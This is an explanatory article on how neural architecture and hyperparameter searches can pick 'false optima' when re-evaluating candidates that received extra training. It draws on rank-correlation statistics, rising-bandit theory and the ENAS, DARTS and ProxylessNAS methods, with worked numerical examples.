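# False optima in model search: when training the chosen candidates makes their re-evaluation circular

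## How searches score model configurations, and when a re-check stops being independent

Model search is the practice of trying many possible designs for a machine-learning model and keeping the best one. The designs may differ in architecture (which operations a network contains and how they connect), in the mechanism that each layer uses, or in training settings such as the learning rate. One complete setting of all these choices is a configuration, or candidate. Full training of every candidate would reveal the best one, but there are usually far too many candidates for that. Many searches therefore ration their training roughly as follows:

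1. Train all the candidates a little and score them.
2. Give most of the remaining training to the candidates with the highest scores.
3. Score the candidates again.
4. Keep the leader, which is usually further ahead than before.

The second score is weak evidence that the search picked the right candidate, because the leaders had extra training between the two scorings and their rivals had little or none. A leader picked by mistake would probably have pulled ahead too. *Super Apriel* (Ostapenko, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a candidate a false optimum if it ranks first only because it received more training than its rivals. The re-evaluation in step 3 is circular when it confirms a choice because that choice decided which candidates got the extra training.

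### Candidates, supernets and cheap scores

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a small, well-documented example from neural architecture search, the branch of model search that deals with network designs. Its image classifiers are built by stacking copies of one small block, called a cell. A cell has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection takes one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. Dong and Yang trained each one separately on three image datasets, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) each time, and published the accuracy after every epoch.

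Training a candidate by itself in this way is called stand-alone training, and most architecture searches are meant to predict its result. *How Does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2020) uses the term "ground truth" for a candidate's performance after independent and sufficient training. Once a benchmark holds these results for a whole search space, a researcher can run a search, look up the candidate it returned and compare it with the best one the search visited. The difference in quality is the selection regret. Outside such benchmarks the regret is normally unknown, since nobody has trained the candidates the search passed over.

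Even this ground truth depends on a training recipe. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 candidates with one set of hyperparameters, which they concede may disadvantage some architectures. Training every candidate is also feasible only in small search spaces. Super Apriel, a language model with 48 layers and a choice of four mechanisms in each, has 4⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, candidates.

Searches of realistic size therefore rely on proxy scores, which stand in for a candidate's quality after full training and take less compute to measure. One proxy is a short training run. For one of their datasets, Dong and Yang also provide 12-epoch runs, in which the learning rate falls to zero by the end, as it does over 200 epochs in the full version. Another proxy is a reduced version of the task. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, list the usual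 reductions, including fewer layers, fewer channels and a smaller share of the training data. They found that these shortcuts weaken the match between proxy scores and the results of training each candidate on its own.

The most important proxy for this subject comes from a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate architecture. At each training step, the program picks one candidate, runs a batch of data through that candidate's parts of the network, and updates only those parts. To score a candidate later, the program switches on the same parts, with whatever weights they have by then, and measures accuracy on validation data. According to Yu and colleagues, because no candidate needs its own training run, this reduced the compute for a search from thousands of GPU hours to just a few.

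The saving comes from weight sharing. Candidates use the same parameters, so training one of them also changes others. In a supernet for the NAS-Bench-201 cells, the 3-by-3 convolution on any given connection belongs to 3,125 candidates, a fifth of the total, and a single update to it alters all their scores. A supernet also needs a rule for choosing which candidate to train at each step. Uniform sampling chooses candidates without regard to their scores, while targeted training chooses only or mostly those that an earlier score selected, so their parts receive most of the updates.

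All of this depends on the assumption that a candidate's score inside the supernet indicates how well it would do after stand-alone training. Shared weights usually lower every candidate's accuracy, but the search still works if it ranks the candidates in the right order, so tests of the assumption compare rankings rather than scores.

### How well two rankings agree

Two statistics are standard for comparing a pair of rankings, such as the order of the candidates at an early checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and their order at the end. Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between each candidate's two ranks. For n candidates, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* entry gives the formula

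ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking each pair of candidates. A pair is concordant if both rankings place the same candidate higher, and discordant otherwise. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives an equivalent formula.) Both statistics range from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, and both average zero for unrelated rankings.

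Suppose four candidates are ranked A, B, C, D at an early checkpoint. The table gives both statistics for several possible final orders.

| Final order | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| B, C, D, A | −0.2 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, A and B are swapped. Their rank differences are 1 and −1, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the six pairs, five are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 4/6.

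The third row has the same values as the second, although the early winner keeps its place in one and loses it in the other. Neither statistic gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, where a search makes its choice. The correlation can therefore be high even when the early winner is the wrong choice, especially when there are many candidates. If the early leader among 1,000 candidates ends up tenth, and the nine that overtake it each move up one place, rho is still above 0.999999.

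By contrast, when many candidates have almost the same accuracy, tiny differences reorder them and lower tau without mattering in practice. Yu and colleagues therefore give two architectures the same rank if their stand-alone accuracies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, and call the resulting measure sparse Kendall-tau. Near-ties do not explain every low value, however. In some of their searches on NAS-Bench-101, an earlier benchmark of 423,624 architectures, the threshold merged the top 3,000 models into nine ranks, but sparse Kendall-tau was still only 0.2.

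Kendall's W extends the comparison to more than two rankings, for instance those at all the checkpoints of a training run. Add up each candidate's ranks over the m rankings, and let S be the sum of squared deviations of these n totals from their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Take three candidates at three checkpoints, with the order A, B, C at two of them and B, A, C at the last. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, their mean is 6, and S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. W is therefore 168/216, or about 0.78. *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction*, a psychometrics paper, applies the same statistic to see how consistently a method orders test questions across 1,000 data sets. Ostapenko and colleagues use Spearman's rho to compare each checkpoint of Super Apriel with the last one, and W to compare all the checkpoints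 together.

These statistics describe rank stability, or how well a ranking at one time agrees with later rankings, but they do not explain why a ranking is wrong. A candidate can rank first without being the best for at least three reasons, which need different remedies.

### Selection noise

Every score is a measurement on a limited set of data, and luck is part of it. For one of its datasets, NAS-Bench-201 uses 5,000 validation images. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% will score within about 0.65 points of that figure on roughly two thirds of such image sets. Now suppose that a search compares 100 candidates, all with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, and that their errors are independent. The best of them will score about 71.6% on average. The extra 1.6 points are pure luck, and the search has picked the winner for having them. (Real candidates see the same images and tend to fail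 on the same ones, so the effect is usually smaller.)

Fresh data removes this error from the winner's score. On 5,000 images that played no part in the selection, the winner is no longer likely to benefit from luck, so its expected score drops back to 70%. Dong and Yang keep a separate test set of the same size for this dataset. A fresh test stops luck from inflating the reported score, but it does not undo a poor choice that luck has already caused. The search can correct that choice if it also scores the close rivals on the fresh images.

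Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected winner the winner's curse. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described the related practice of "double dipping", which means using the same data to select measurements and then to analyse them. They selected points in brain scans using all their data, then decoded the subjects' task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave an equivalent result on random numbers, but that result fell to chance when they used independent data for the selection.

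### Sharing bias

The weights in a supernet are a compromise among all the candidates that use them, and they suit some candidates better than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of this in five search spaces. They trained all their supernets with uniform sampling, so preferential sampling of certain candidates during training cannot explain their results.

The correlation between supernet scores and ground truth reached 0.7 on NAS-Bench-201. It could fall below zero on a space of small recurrent networks for language modelling, and a search guided by the supernet could do worse there than a random one. Longer training did not reliably improve the correlation. In one image-classification space, it fell from 0.54 after 64 epochs to around 0.2 later.

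The bias is partly related to model size, as supernet rankings often resembled a ranking by number of parameters. On NAS-Bench-101, parameter count alone had a correlation of 0.67 with ground truth, higher than any of the supernets. The bias also involves particular operations. On NAS-Bench-201, the supernet gave high scores to cells with a 3-by-3 convolution between input and output, but almost all the architectures with the best stand-alone accuracy had a skip connection there.

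The errors were also consistent. Supernets trained for different numbers of epochs produced much the same ranking, even in the search space where that ranking ran against the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues saw similar consistency across datasets, hyperparameters and training tricks. Agreement among repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that a supernet has found the right order. Testing on fresh validation images doesn't solve the problem, because the candidate would still use the same ill-fitting weights. The direct remedy is to train the candidates separately and compare the results, which is practical for a shortlist. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing can find architectures in the top 10% but has difficulty picking out the best.

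Many papers judge a supernet by the mean accuracy of a random sample of its candidates, but a rise in this mean does not show that the ranking has improved. Yu and colleagues computed the mean over 200 architectures and found that it poorly predicted the stand-alone performance of the model that the search finally selects.

### Training-induced advantage

A leader can also score higher because the search chose it. This error does not depend on luck, and it can arise even when candidates share no weights. A search can cause it just by training its candidates separately, pausing them all, and resuming only the best.

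A little notation makes the problem exact. Let L(t) be the true quality of the leader after t steps of training, and R(t) that of a rival. The search scores both after t steps, prefers the leader, and trains it for a further T steps while the rival stays where it was. At the second scoring the true gap between them is

L(t + T) − R(t) = [L(t + T) − R(t + T)] + [R(t + T) − R(t)].

The first bracket is the gap that would exist between the leader and the rival if both had received the same training. The search needs to be based on this gap, which is negative if the search picked the wrong candidate. The second bracket is the improvement the rival would have made with the extra steps, which is positive whenever training helps. If this improvement is larger than the leader's shortfall in the first bracket, the leader scores higher in the second scoring even though it is the worse configuration.

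Fresh test data does not solve this problem. A measured score is the true quality plus noise, and new images remove the part of the noise that favoured the winner. With a large enough test set, the measured gap gets arbitrarily close to the left-hand side of the equation. But neither bracket on the right contains any noise, and measuring their sum cannot separate them. Separating them requires R(t + T), the rival's quality after equal training, which cannot be measured because no rival with that training exists.

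In a supernet, the rival shares some weights with the leader, so training the leader may also raise or lower the rival's score. The measured gap between them then includes this change, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The comparison still does not measure how the rival would score if it had been trained as much as the leader.

The second scoring still has some value. If a leader fails to improve with extra training, or ends up below rivals that had none, something is wrong with the choice. If the search trained several leaders equally, the second score also compares them fairly with one another, at least where they share no weights. It gives no information about the candidates that the search dropped. Usually the leader moves further ahead, but this is expected whether the original choice was right or wrong, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence in that choice.

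### Two questions about the same model

The trained leader in this example really is better than its rivals as they stand, and a held-out test (one on data that neither the training nor the selection used) will measure its accuracy correctly. But the test does not show whether the configuration was the right choice, because that depends on how the other configurations would have scored after the same training.

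Which of the two questions matters more depends on how the result will be used. A company that plans to deploy the model with its present weights mainly needs the answer to the first. If the search has settled on a false optimum, the company misses a better model that the same training could have produced, but it will still know how good its own model is. The second question matters more to anyone who takes the configuration without the weights, such as a researcher who publishes an architecture as an improvement on others, or a team that retrains the winning design from scratch at a larger size. Retraining from scratch removes the head start, but it reveals a wrong choice only if someone retrains the competing configurations as well.

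A good argument for accepting the risk is that uniform sampling spends most of its computation on candidates that nobody will use. Ostapenko and colleagues point out that if the early ranking is right, a search can concentrate on the best candidates from the start and get better models from the same budget. If the ranking is still changing, a search that commits early may settle on the wrong candidates. The dispute over targeted training is largely about which of these situations a given search is in. The leaders' second scores cannot show which, because they would rise in both.

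Training all the candidates equally can show whether early rankings are reliable, because changes in the ranking can't then result from some candidates getting more training than others. Dong and Yang did this for NAS-Bench-201, a small search space of 15,625 architectures. They ranked the architectures by validation accuracy at several points in training and compared each ranking with the one by final test accuracy. The match improved gradually during training, so a search that made its choice in the early epochs would have used a ranking that still differed noticeably from the final one.

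## A mathematical model: options that improve only when trained

An early ranking can be wrong without any noise or shared weights, simply because some candidates learn faster than others. Suppose a search compares two candidates, A and B, whose scores depend only on their own training. With n in thousands of training steps,

A(n) = 80 − 30·exp(−n/10)

B(n) = 90 − 50·exp(−n/20).

Option A starts at 50 and levels off at 80. Option B starts at 40 and levels off at 90, but it approaches its limit half as fast.

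The search trains both candidates for 5,000 steps, and A leads 61.8 to 51.1. It then trains only A for another 40,000 steps and scores both again. A now leads 79.7 to 51.1. With the same extra training B would have reached 84.7, so A is a false optimum, even though the second scoring appears to confirm the choice. The 28.6-point gap at the second scoring is the sum of the gap after equal training (−5.1 points) and the improvement that B missed (33.7 points).

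Equal training does not always prevent this mistake. If the search had split its 50 thousand steps equally between the two candidates, A would still have led, by 77.5 to 75.7. The curves cross where A(n) = B(n). With x = exp(−n/20), this becomes 3x² − 5x + 1 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.232, so n is about 29.2 thousand steps. Any equal comparison before that point favours A. However, equal comparisons can show that A's lead is shrinking, which the unequal comparison cannot. The lead falls from 10.7 points at 5 thousand steps each to 1.9 at 25 thousand, where B is improving nearly three times as fast as A.

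| Training of A (thousand steps) | Training of B (thousand steps) | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 61.8 | 51.1 | A |
| 45 | 5 | 79.7 | 51.1 | A |
| 25 | 25 | 77.5 | 75.7 | A |
| 45 | 45 | 79.7 | 84.7 | B |

### Bandits with improving arms

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner pulls one of k options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In an improving (or rising) bandit, an arm's reward grows with the number of times the learner has pulled it. Here an arm is a candidate, a pull is a thousand training steps, and the reward is the score.

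Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) introduced the model in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*. Their main example is workers who get better at a task through practice. They show that if rewards never fall with practice, the best plan is to pull a single arm in every round, so the learner's problem is to find out which one.

They also distinguish two ways of measuring regret, the reward a learner loses by choosing badly. In their example, one arm always pays 0.1 and the other pays i/T on its i-th pull. If T = 1,000 and the learner always pulls the constant arm, the other arm would have paid only 0.001 in any given round, because it had never been pulled. External regret compares the arms round by round in this way, so it counts no loss. Policy regret counts the difference between the 100 the learner earned and the 500.5 it would have earned by pulling the other arm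 throughout. A circular re-evaluation makes the same comparison as external regret, since it sets the trained leader against its rivals in their present state, but a search needs the comparison that policy regret makes.

Heidari and colleagues add up the rewards from all the rounds, but in a search, usually only the final score matters. These two objectives can favour different candidates. If a single candidate gets all the pulls, A has the higher total until the 66th pull, although B has the higher score from the 30th. A learner who earns the score at every pull would therefore be right to choose A for a run of 45 pulls.

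### Why greedy choice fails

A greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest current reward. The search in the example does the same after its first scoring. B's score stays at 51.1 however long the search runs, so the search never switches to B. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward*, call arms like A "early gifted" and arms like B "late bloomers".

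This failure is specific to arms that improve with use, because each pull of the wrong arm makes it look better. If rewards instead fall with use, a greedy learner that picks the wrong arm sees its reward drop until another arm looks better, and then switches. Heidari and colleagues prove that for k arms with falling rewards between 0 and 1, a greedy algorithm loses at most k in total, however many rounds there are.

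To do better than greedy, a learner has to estimate how far a neglected arm could still rise, which takes an assumption about the curves. The usual one is diminishing returns, or concavity, which means that no pull adds more than the one before:

f(n + 1) − f(n) ≤ f(n) − f(n − 1).

Both A and B satisfy it. It means an arm's curve will at worst stay flat from now on and at best keep rising at its latest rate. Heidari and colleagues use these limits in an algorithm that pulls every remaining arm once per phase and drops an arm when its best case is worse than another arm's worst case.

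The same limits can be used to determine which candidate will have the better final score, here after 45 thousand steps. After 25 thousand steps each, A must end between 77.5 and 82.7, and B between 75.7 and 90.4. A is ahead, but the ranges overlap, so the search should not yet commit. The ranges separate at 33 thousand steps each, when B already has 80.4 and A can reach at most 80.3. By then the search has used 66 thousand steps, more than the 50 thousand it had in the example.

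Heidari and colleagues prove two theorems about their algorithm, for curves that are increasing, concave and between 0 and 1, and a known number of rounds T:

- The policy regret is at most k·τ(T), where τ(T) is the number of pulls per arm needed to separate the best arm from the others. No algorithm can guarantee a bound of a smaller order.
- For any fixed set of such curves, the regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

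Concavity is essential here. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) proves that without it there are two-armed problems in which every learner's regret grows in proportion to T, even when the rewards never fall and contain no noise. The learner can't tell whether a poor-looking arm will improve sharply later, so it risks heavy losses whether it keeps pulling that arm or gives up on it.

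With concavity, they bound the regret of an optimistic algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest best case. For noise-free rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

2k + k·T^q·Υ(⌈T/k⌉, q)

for every q between 0 and 1. To compute Υ(M, q), take the largest improvement that any arm makes at each of its first M − 1 steps, raise it to the power q and add up the results. If improvements shrink exponentially, as they do for A and B, this sum stays bounded for any fixed q above 0, and regret per round falls towards zero. Noise adds a term that grows roughly as T^(2/3). In one of their simulations, with two arms whose better one showed its advantage only after many pulls, the algorithm merely kept pace with conventional methods for about 20,000 rounds and then overtook them all.

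### How much training it takes to identify the best option

In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) study the problem closest to model search. They define the best arm as the one that would have the highest expected reward if it alone received the whole budget T. With a budget of 50 thousand steps, B would reach 85.9 and A 79.8, so B is the best arm.

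They judge an algorithm by its probability of naming the wrong arm and by its simple regret, which is the gap between the best arm's fully trained score and the named arm's current score. These measures can rank outcomes differently. If the search names A after 45 thousand steps, it has the wrong configuration but a simple regret of only 6.2 points. If it names B after 25 thousand, it has the right configuration but a simple regret of 10.2. Naming A is better if the model will be deployed immediately, but naming B is better if it will be retrained from scratch.

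Mussi and colleagues propose two algorithms, including R-UCBE, an optimistic one that projects each arm's latest rate of improvement to the end of the budget, with an allowance for noise. In a noise-free version of the example, after 5 thousand steps on each arm, the projections are 147.9 for A and 140.9 for B. Scores can't exceed 100, but the algorithm only compares the projections. After another thousand steps on A, its projection falls to 139.7, and the algorithm switches to B. By the end, A has had 19 thousand steps and scores 75.5, while B has had 31 thousand and scores 79.4. R-UCBE still recommends A, because it picks the arm with the highest projection, and A's is 90.1 to B's 89.7. It explored far better than the greedy search, but 50 thousand steps were too few for it to identify B as the better arm.

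The other algorithm, R-SR, works in phases. In each phase, it trains the remaining arms equally and drops the one with the lowest average over its recent rewards, until one is left. With two arms and a budget of 50, it compares them after 24 thousand steps each, when A leads by 77.3 to 74.9, and wrongly drops B.

Their theorem for R-SR gives conditions that make this unlikely. If the curves are increasing and concave, and the best arm has nearly stopped improving by each comparison, the probability of error falls exponentially with the budget. More exactly, the second condition is that T times the best arm's increment shortly before the comparison is at most half the final gap to a specified rival. This is stricter than necessary in the example. If R-SR averages the last quarter of the rewards, the example meets the condition only from a budget of about 260 thousand steps, although R-SR already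 picks B from 67 thousand.

Some minimum is nonetheless unavoidable. Suppose that no arm's improvement at its n-th pull exceeds (β − 1)·n^(−β), where β is above 1 and a larger value means that the curves flatten sooner. Mussi and colleagues prove that, with enough arms, every algorithm faces some noise-free problem in which it does no better than guessing at certain budgets, unless T is at least the sum, over all the inferior arms, of

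(1 / (8Δ))^(1/(β − 1)),

where Δ is that arm's final gap to the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a gap of 0.01, this comes to 12.5 pulls per inferior arm if β is 2, and about 156 if β is 1.5. Close rivals that improve slowly are therefore the expensive ones to rule out. An early stop saves the most compute in just those searches where it is least safe.

### Worst-case guarantees

The theorem that regret per round tends to zero assumes that the curves stay fixed as the run gets longer. If the curves can depend on the length of the run, this guarantee can fail. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives an example with two concave arms. Both rise at the same rate until pull T/2, when one levels off at 1/2 while the other continues to 1. The learner cannot tell which arm it is pulling until it has used half its pulls,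 and by then switching would no longer increase its total reward. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) also uses pairs of problems that look identical for a set number of early pulls.

Regret proportional to T is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, so theorists instead use the ratio of the best possible total reward to the learner's. Patil and colleagues construct problems in which this ratio is at least k/2, and give an algorithm that keeps it within a constant multiple of k without knowing T. Round robin does badly, with a ratio between k²/2 and 8k², because it trains all the arms equally to the end and never concentrates its pulls on the best one.

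Random choice improves on this. Blum and Ravichandran prove that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio below √k/3. In their hard case, all the arms look the same for the first T/√k pulls, and then all but one level off. A learner can take only about √k arms past that point, so it probably misses the good one. They also give an algorithm that stays within a constant multiple of √k if it knows the best arm's final reward and T is at least 2k. An appendix extends their results to the highest single reward, which is closer to the goal of a search.

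When the final reward was unknown, their guarantee was worse by a factor of log k. Li (2026), in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits*, removes that factor with a simple method. It picks about √k arms at random, divides half the budget equally among them, and spends the other half on the leader. The ratio is below 7√k. Li also points out that the k/2 bound of Patil and colleagues holds only for algorithms that make no random choices.

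These guarantees are too loose to identify the best candidate in a realistic search. With 100 candidates, 7√k is 70, while the scores of A and B after equal training differ by about 6%. Somewhat better ratios are possible when the curves rise early. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) assumes that after a fraction s of the run every arm has at least s^β of its final reward, for some β between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in the identification theorem.) The best achievable ratio then grows as k^(β/(1+β)), which is √k for β = 1 and the cube root of k for β = 1/2.

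Still, like the searches at issue here, Li's method scores a group of candidates after equal training and then commits to the leader. In the worst case, no method can beat it by more than a constant factor, so targeted training can be a sensible use of a limited budget.

### Successive halving

Successive halving, a common method for choosing hyperparameters, also stops training the candidates that do worse. It starts with many candidates, trains them all for a short time, keeps the better half, doubles the total training of each remaining candidate, and repeats. With 16 candidates, it might train all of them to 5 thousand steps, the best eight to 10 thousand, the best four to 20 thousand and the best two to 40 thousand. The first round takes 80 thousand steps across all candidates, and each later round adds 40 thousand.

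Successive halving differs from the circular pattern because it normally ranks survivors against one another after equal training and does not count a survivor's lead over candidates dropped earlier as evidence. If A and B both reach the last round, B wins by 83.2 to 79.5. But B must first make the top eight with a score of 51.1, the top four with 59.7 and the top two with 71.6. If B misses any of these cuts, the final comparison is fair but does not include the best candidate.

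The method therefore avoids rewarding a candidate for extra training, but it can still eliminate candidates that improve slowly at first. A longer first round reduces that risk but leaves room for fewer candidates. Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, runs it several times with different first-round lengths, so that it does not depend on a single guess about the right length.

### When training one option changes another

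So far B has gained nothing from A's training, but in a supernet it might, because the two can share weights. Suppose that half of A's extra training also counts for B. After the search gives A its 40 thousand extra steps, B scores 75.7, as if it had trained for 25 thousand steps on its own. A's lead shrinks from 28.6 points to 4.0, but A still wrongly wins. Because the comparison now looks much fairer, the result may be more convincing than it should be. For B to come out ahead in the second scoring, about two thirds of A's extra training would have to carry over.

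Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, study arms that affect one another. Each arm is a point in a graph, and pulling it also advances every arm linked to it, although the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. With no links, the arms are "rested" and improve only when pulled, as in the original example. If every arm is linked to every other, they are "restless" and all improve in each round whatever the learner does. Greedy choice is then the best policy for a learner who can see all the current rewards, because the arms have always had equal training. If A and B were linked, both would have received all 50 thousand training steps by the second scoring, and B's lead of 85.9 to 79.8 would reveal the mistake.

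Between these extremes, the problem is much harder. Genalti and colleagues prove that for rising concave arms and an arbitrary graph, finding the policy with the highest total reward is NP-hard, even for someone who knows every curve and every link. This means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. The exception is a graph that splits into separate groups in which every arm is linked to every other. There the best policy stays within one group and always pulls the arm with the highest current reward.

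A supernet rarely has this structure. Two candidates may share most of their layers or only one, but the links in this model are all or nothing, so it does not cover even the half-shared example above. The model also leaves out harm between linked arms, because in a rising bandit every pull leaves them at least as good as before. In a real supernet, an update that suits one candidate can make shared weights worse for another. If training A had lowered B's score from 51.1 to 45, A's lead would have grown to 34.7 points without A being any better.

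### Where the model fits real searches

The model fits best when a search trains its candidates separately and can pause and resume them. Hyperparameter tuning often works this way, and Blum and colleagues use it as a main example, with each setting as an arm and each epoch as a pull. They also suggest tuning the bandit algorithm on complete learning curves from earlier, similar tasks. These curves show how often early leaders were overtaken, which a search cannot observe if it stops training the candidates that fall behind.

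But real learning curves may not satisfy the assumptions. Metelli and colleagues tested their algorithm by having it choose among seven online learning methods that classified film reviews. It did better than the other bandit algorithms, but they warn that the average curves in a single run may be neither steadily rising nor concave. A curve that stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply exceeds the upper limit on an arm's future performance, so the search is no longer guaranteed to drop candidates safely.

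Validation scores can also fall with further training, for example when a model overfits its training data. Heidari and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can achieve low regret on curves that rise and then fall. Patil and colleagues later reported results for such curves, but these hold only when the number of rounds is known, and only in the limit of long runs.

A candidate's score also depends on the learning-rate schedule, so a function of the number of steps n alone cannot describe it. In NAS-Bench-201, for example, the 12-epoch runs end with a learning rate of zero, so their final scores are not points on the curves of the 200-epoch runs.

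Several of the guarantees also require at least two pulls per arm, which is impossible in a search space as large as Super Apriel's. Almost none of its candidates will ever receive an update as a complete configuration, so the search has to infer their quality from layers they share with other candidates.

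## ENAS, DARTS and ProxylessNAS: early favourites receive more training

In the searches described so far, a program scores its candidates, commits to the leaders and scores them again. ENAS, DARTS and ProxylessNAS, three influential methods from 2018, repeat this cycle many times within one run. They alternate between training the shared weights of a supernet and updating a chooser, the part of the program that determines which operations to favour. The updated chooser then affects the next round of training. An operation with an early lead therefore gets more training, which may keep it in the lead.

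### How each method links scores to training

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, introduced a method known as ENAS. Its chooser is a small recurrent network, the controller, which builds a candidate through a series of random choices and learns the probability of each one. For image classifiers, one round works as follows:

1. The controller stays fixed while the program goes once through the training images. For each batch, the controller samples a candidate, and the program updates only that candidate's weights.
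2. The weights stay fixed while the controller samples more candidates, typically for 2,000 steps. The program measures their accuracy on batches of validation images. If a candidate beats the recent average, the choices that produced it become more likely. If it falls short, they become less likely.
3. The next round of weight training draws its candidates from the new probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a round contains about 352 weight updates. Suppose two operations are candidates for one place in the network. If the controller picks each half the time, each gets about 176 updates. Once it picks one of them 80% of the time, that one gets about 282 updates and the other about 70.

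Pham and colleagues tried to prevent premature convergence by flattening the controller's probabilities and rewarding it for varied choices. This slows the feedback, but candidates that score higher still receive more training.

ENAS found an image-classification cell in 11.5 hours on a single GPU, and the resulting network had a test error of 2.89% after retraining from scratch. To test whether the controller mattered, Pham and colleagues also trained a supernet for whole networks with a controller that never learned. This supernet had an error of 8.92%, against 4.23% for the network that ENAS chose from the same space. The comparison does not isolate the controller, because the ENAS network was retrained from scratch, whereas the 8.92% seems to come from shared weights. Pham and colleagues also fully trained a randomly chosen network, which had an error of 5.86%, but they tried only one.

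Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the controller with a set of adjustable numbers. Wherever the network has to choose an operation, DARTS (short for Differentiable Architecture Search) runs all of them and mixes their outputs:

ō(x) = Σ p_o · o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′).

Each operation o has a number α_o, and the softmax on the right turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The program alternates between adjusting the α's to reduce validation error and adjusting the network's weights to reduce training error. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares.

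In DARTS, every operation takes part in every step, so a favourite gets larger updates rather than more of them. By the chain rule, the gradient for an operation's own weights w_o contains its share as a factor:

∂L/∂w_o = p_o · (∂L/∂ō) · (∂o/∂w_o).

DARTS starts with eight operations, each with a share of 0.125. Liu and colleagues chose equal shares so that every operation would receive enough learning signal early on, but the shares can diverge afterwards. If one convolution rises to 0.3 and another falls to 0.1, the first gets an update three times as large from the same error signal. They trained the weights with stochastic gradient descent, which preserves such differences. An optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, would cancel part of them.

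Separate validation data addresses overfitting, not the extra training that early favourites receive. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the α's and the weights in turn on the same pooled data, the resulting cell had a test error of 4.16%, worse than random search. They suspected that the α's had overfitted the training data.

*ProxylessNAS* (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018) keeps the learned shares but runs only one operation per layer at a time, which saves memory. For each batch, it draws one operation in every layer, with probability equal to the operation's share p_o, and updates only the weights of the drawn operations. If one of seven operations has a share of 0.4 and the others have 0.1 each, the first gets four times as many updates, on average, as each of the others.

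The shares also affect how often ProxylessNAS re-evaluates an operation. To update the α's, it samples two operations according to their shares, then raises one share and lowers the other, leaving the rest unchanged. An operation with a small share therefore gets little training and is rarely re-evaluated, even if it has improved.

All three methods finish by training the chosen architecture from scratch, but they retrain few or no rivals. For ENAS, Pham and colleagues sampled several models from the trained controller, scored them with shared weights and retrained only the best. Liu and colleagues ran DARTS four times, trained the four resulting cells from scratch for 100 epochs each and kept the one that performed best on validation data. This compares the four cells fairly, but the same kind of feedback had shaped all of them during the search.

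### Doubts in 2019

On CIFAR-10, the DARTS cell had a test error of 2.76%, compared with 3.29% for the best of 24 random cells. A year later, several groups asked how much of this success came from the search itself.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Sciuto, Yu and colleagues (2019) compared architectures found by leading search methods with randomly selected ones. They used the same training settings throughout and repeated the searches from several random starting points. On average, the search methods did about as well as random selection. They also used Kendall's tau to compare supernet rankings with stand-alone rankings, and concluded that weight sharing disturbed the order so much that it no longer reflected the candidates' true performance.

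Comparing the search's winner with random architectures avoids circular re-evaluation, because both get the same final training. But the comparison tests each search as a whole, so it cannot show whether a poor result came from noise, ill-fitting shared weights or the feedback between scores and training.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave direct evidence that early rankings can mislead. They trained four recurrent cells for language modelling, each found by a different search, from scratch for up to 3,600 epochs. After 300 epochs, one cell was second, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 63.9 against the leader's 63.8. By the end it was last, one point behind the leader. Li and Talwalkar attribute the change to different rates of convergence. The cells shared no weights and had equal training, so their learning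 curves really did cross, as in the example of candidates A and B. If a chooser had already shifted training towards the early leaders, the later order might never have appeared.

Shared weights make the early signal even less reliable. In one supernet that *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) examined, the correlation between the supernet's ranking and the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs alone. *SGAS* (2019) also reports that DARTS's rankings during the search predicted the final rankings poorly.

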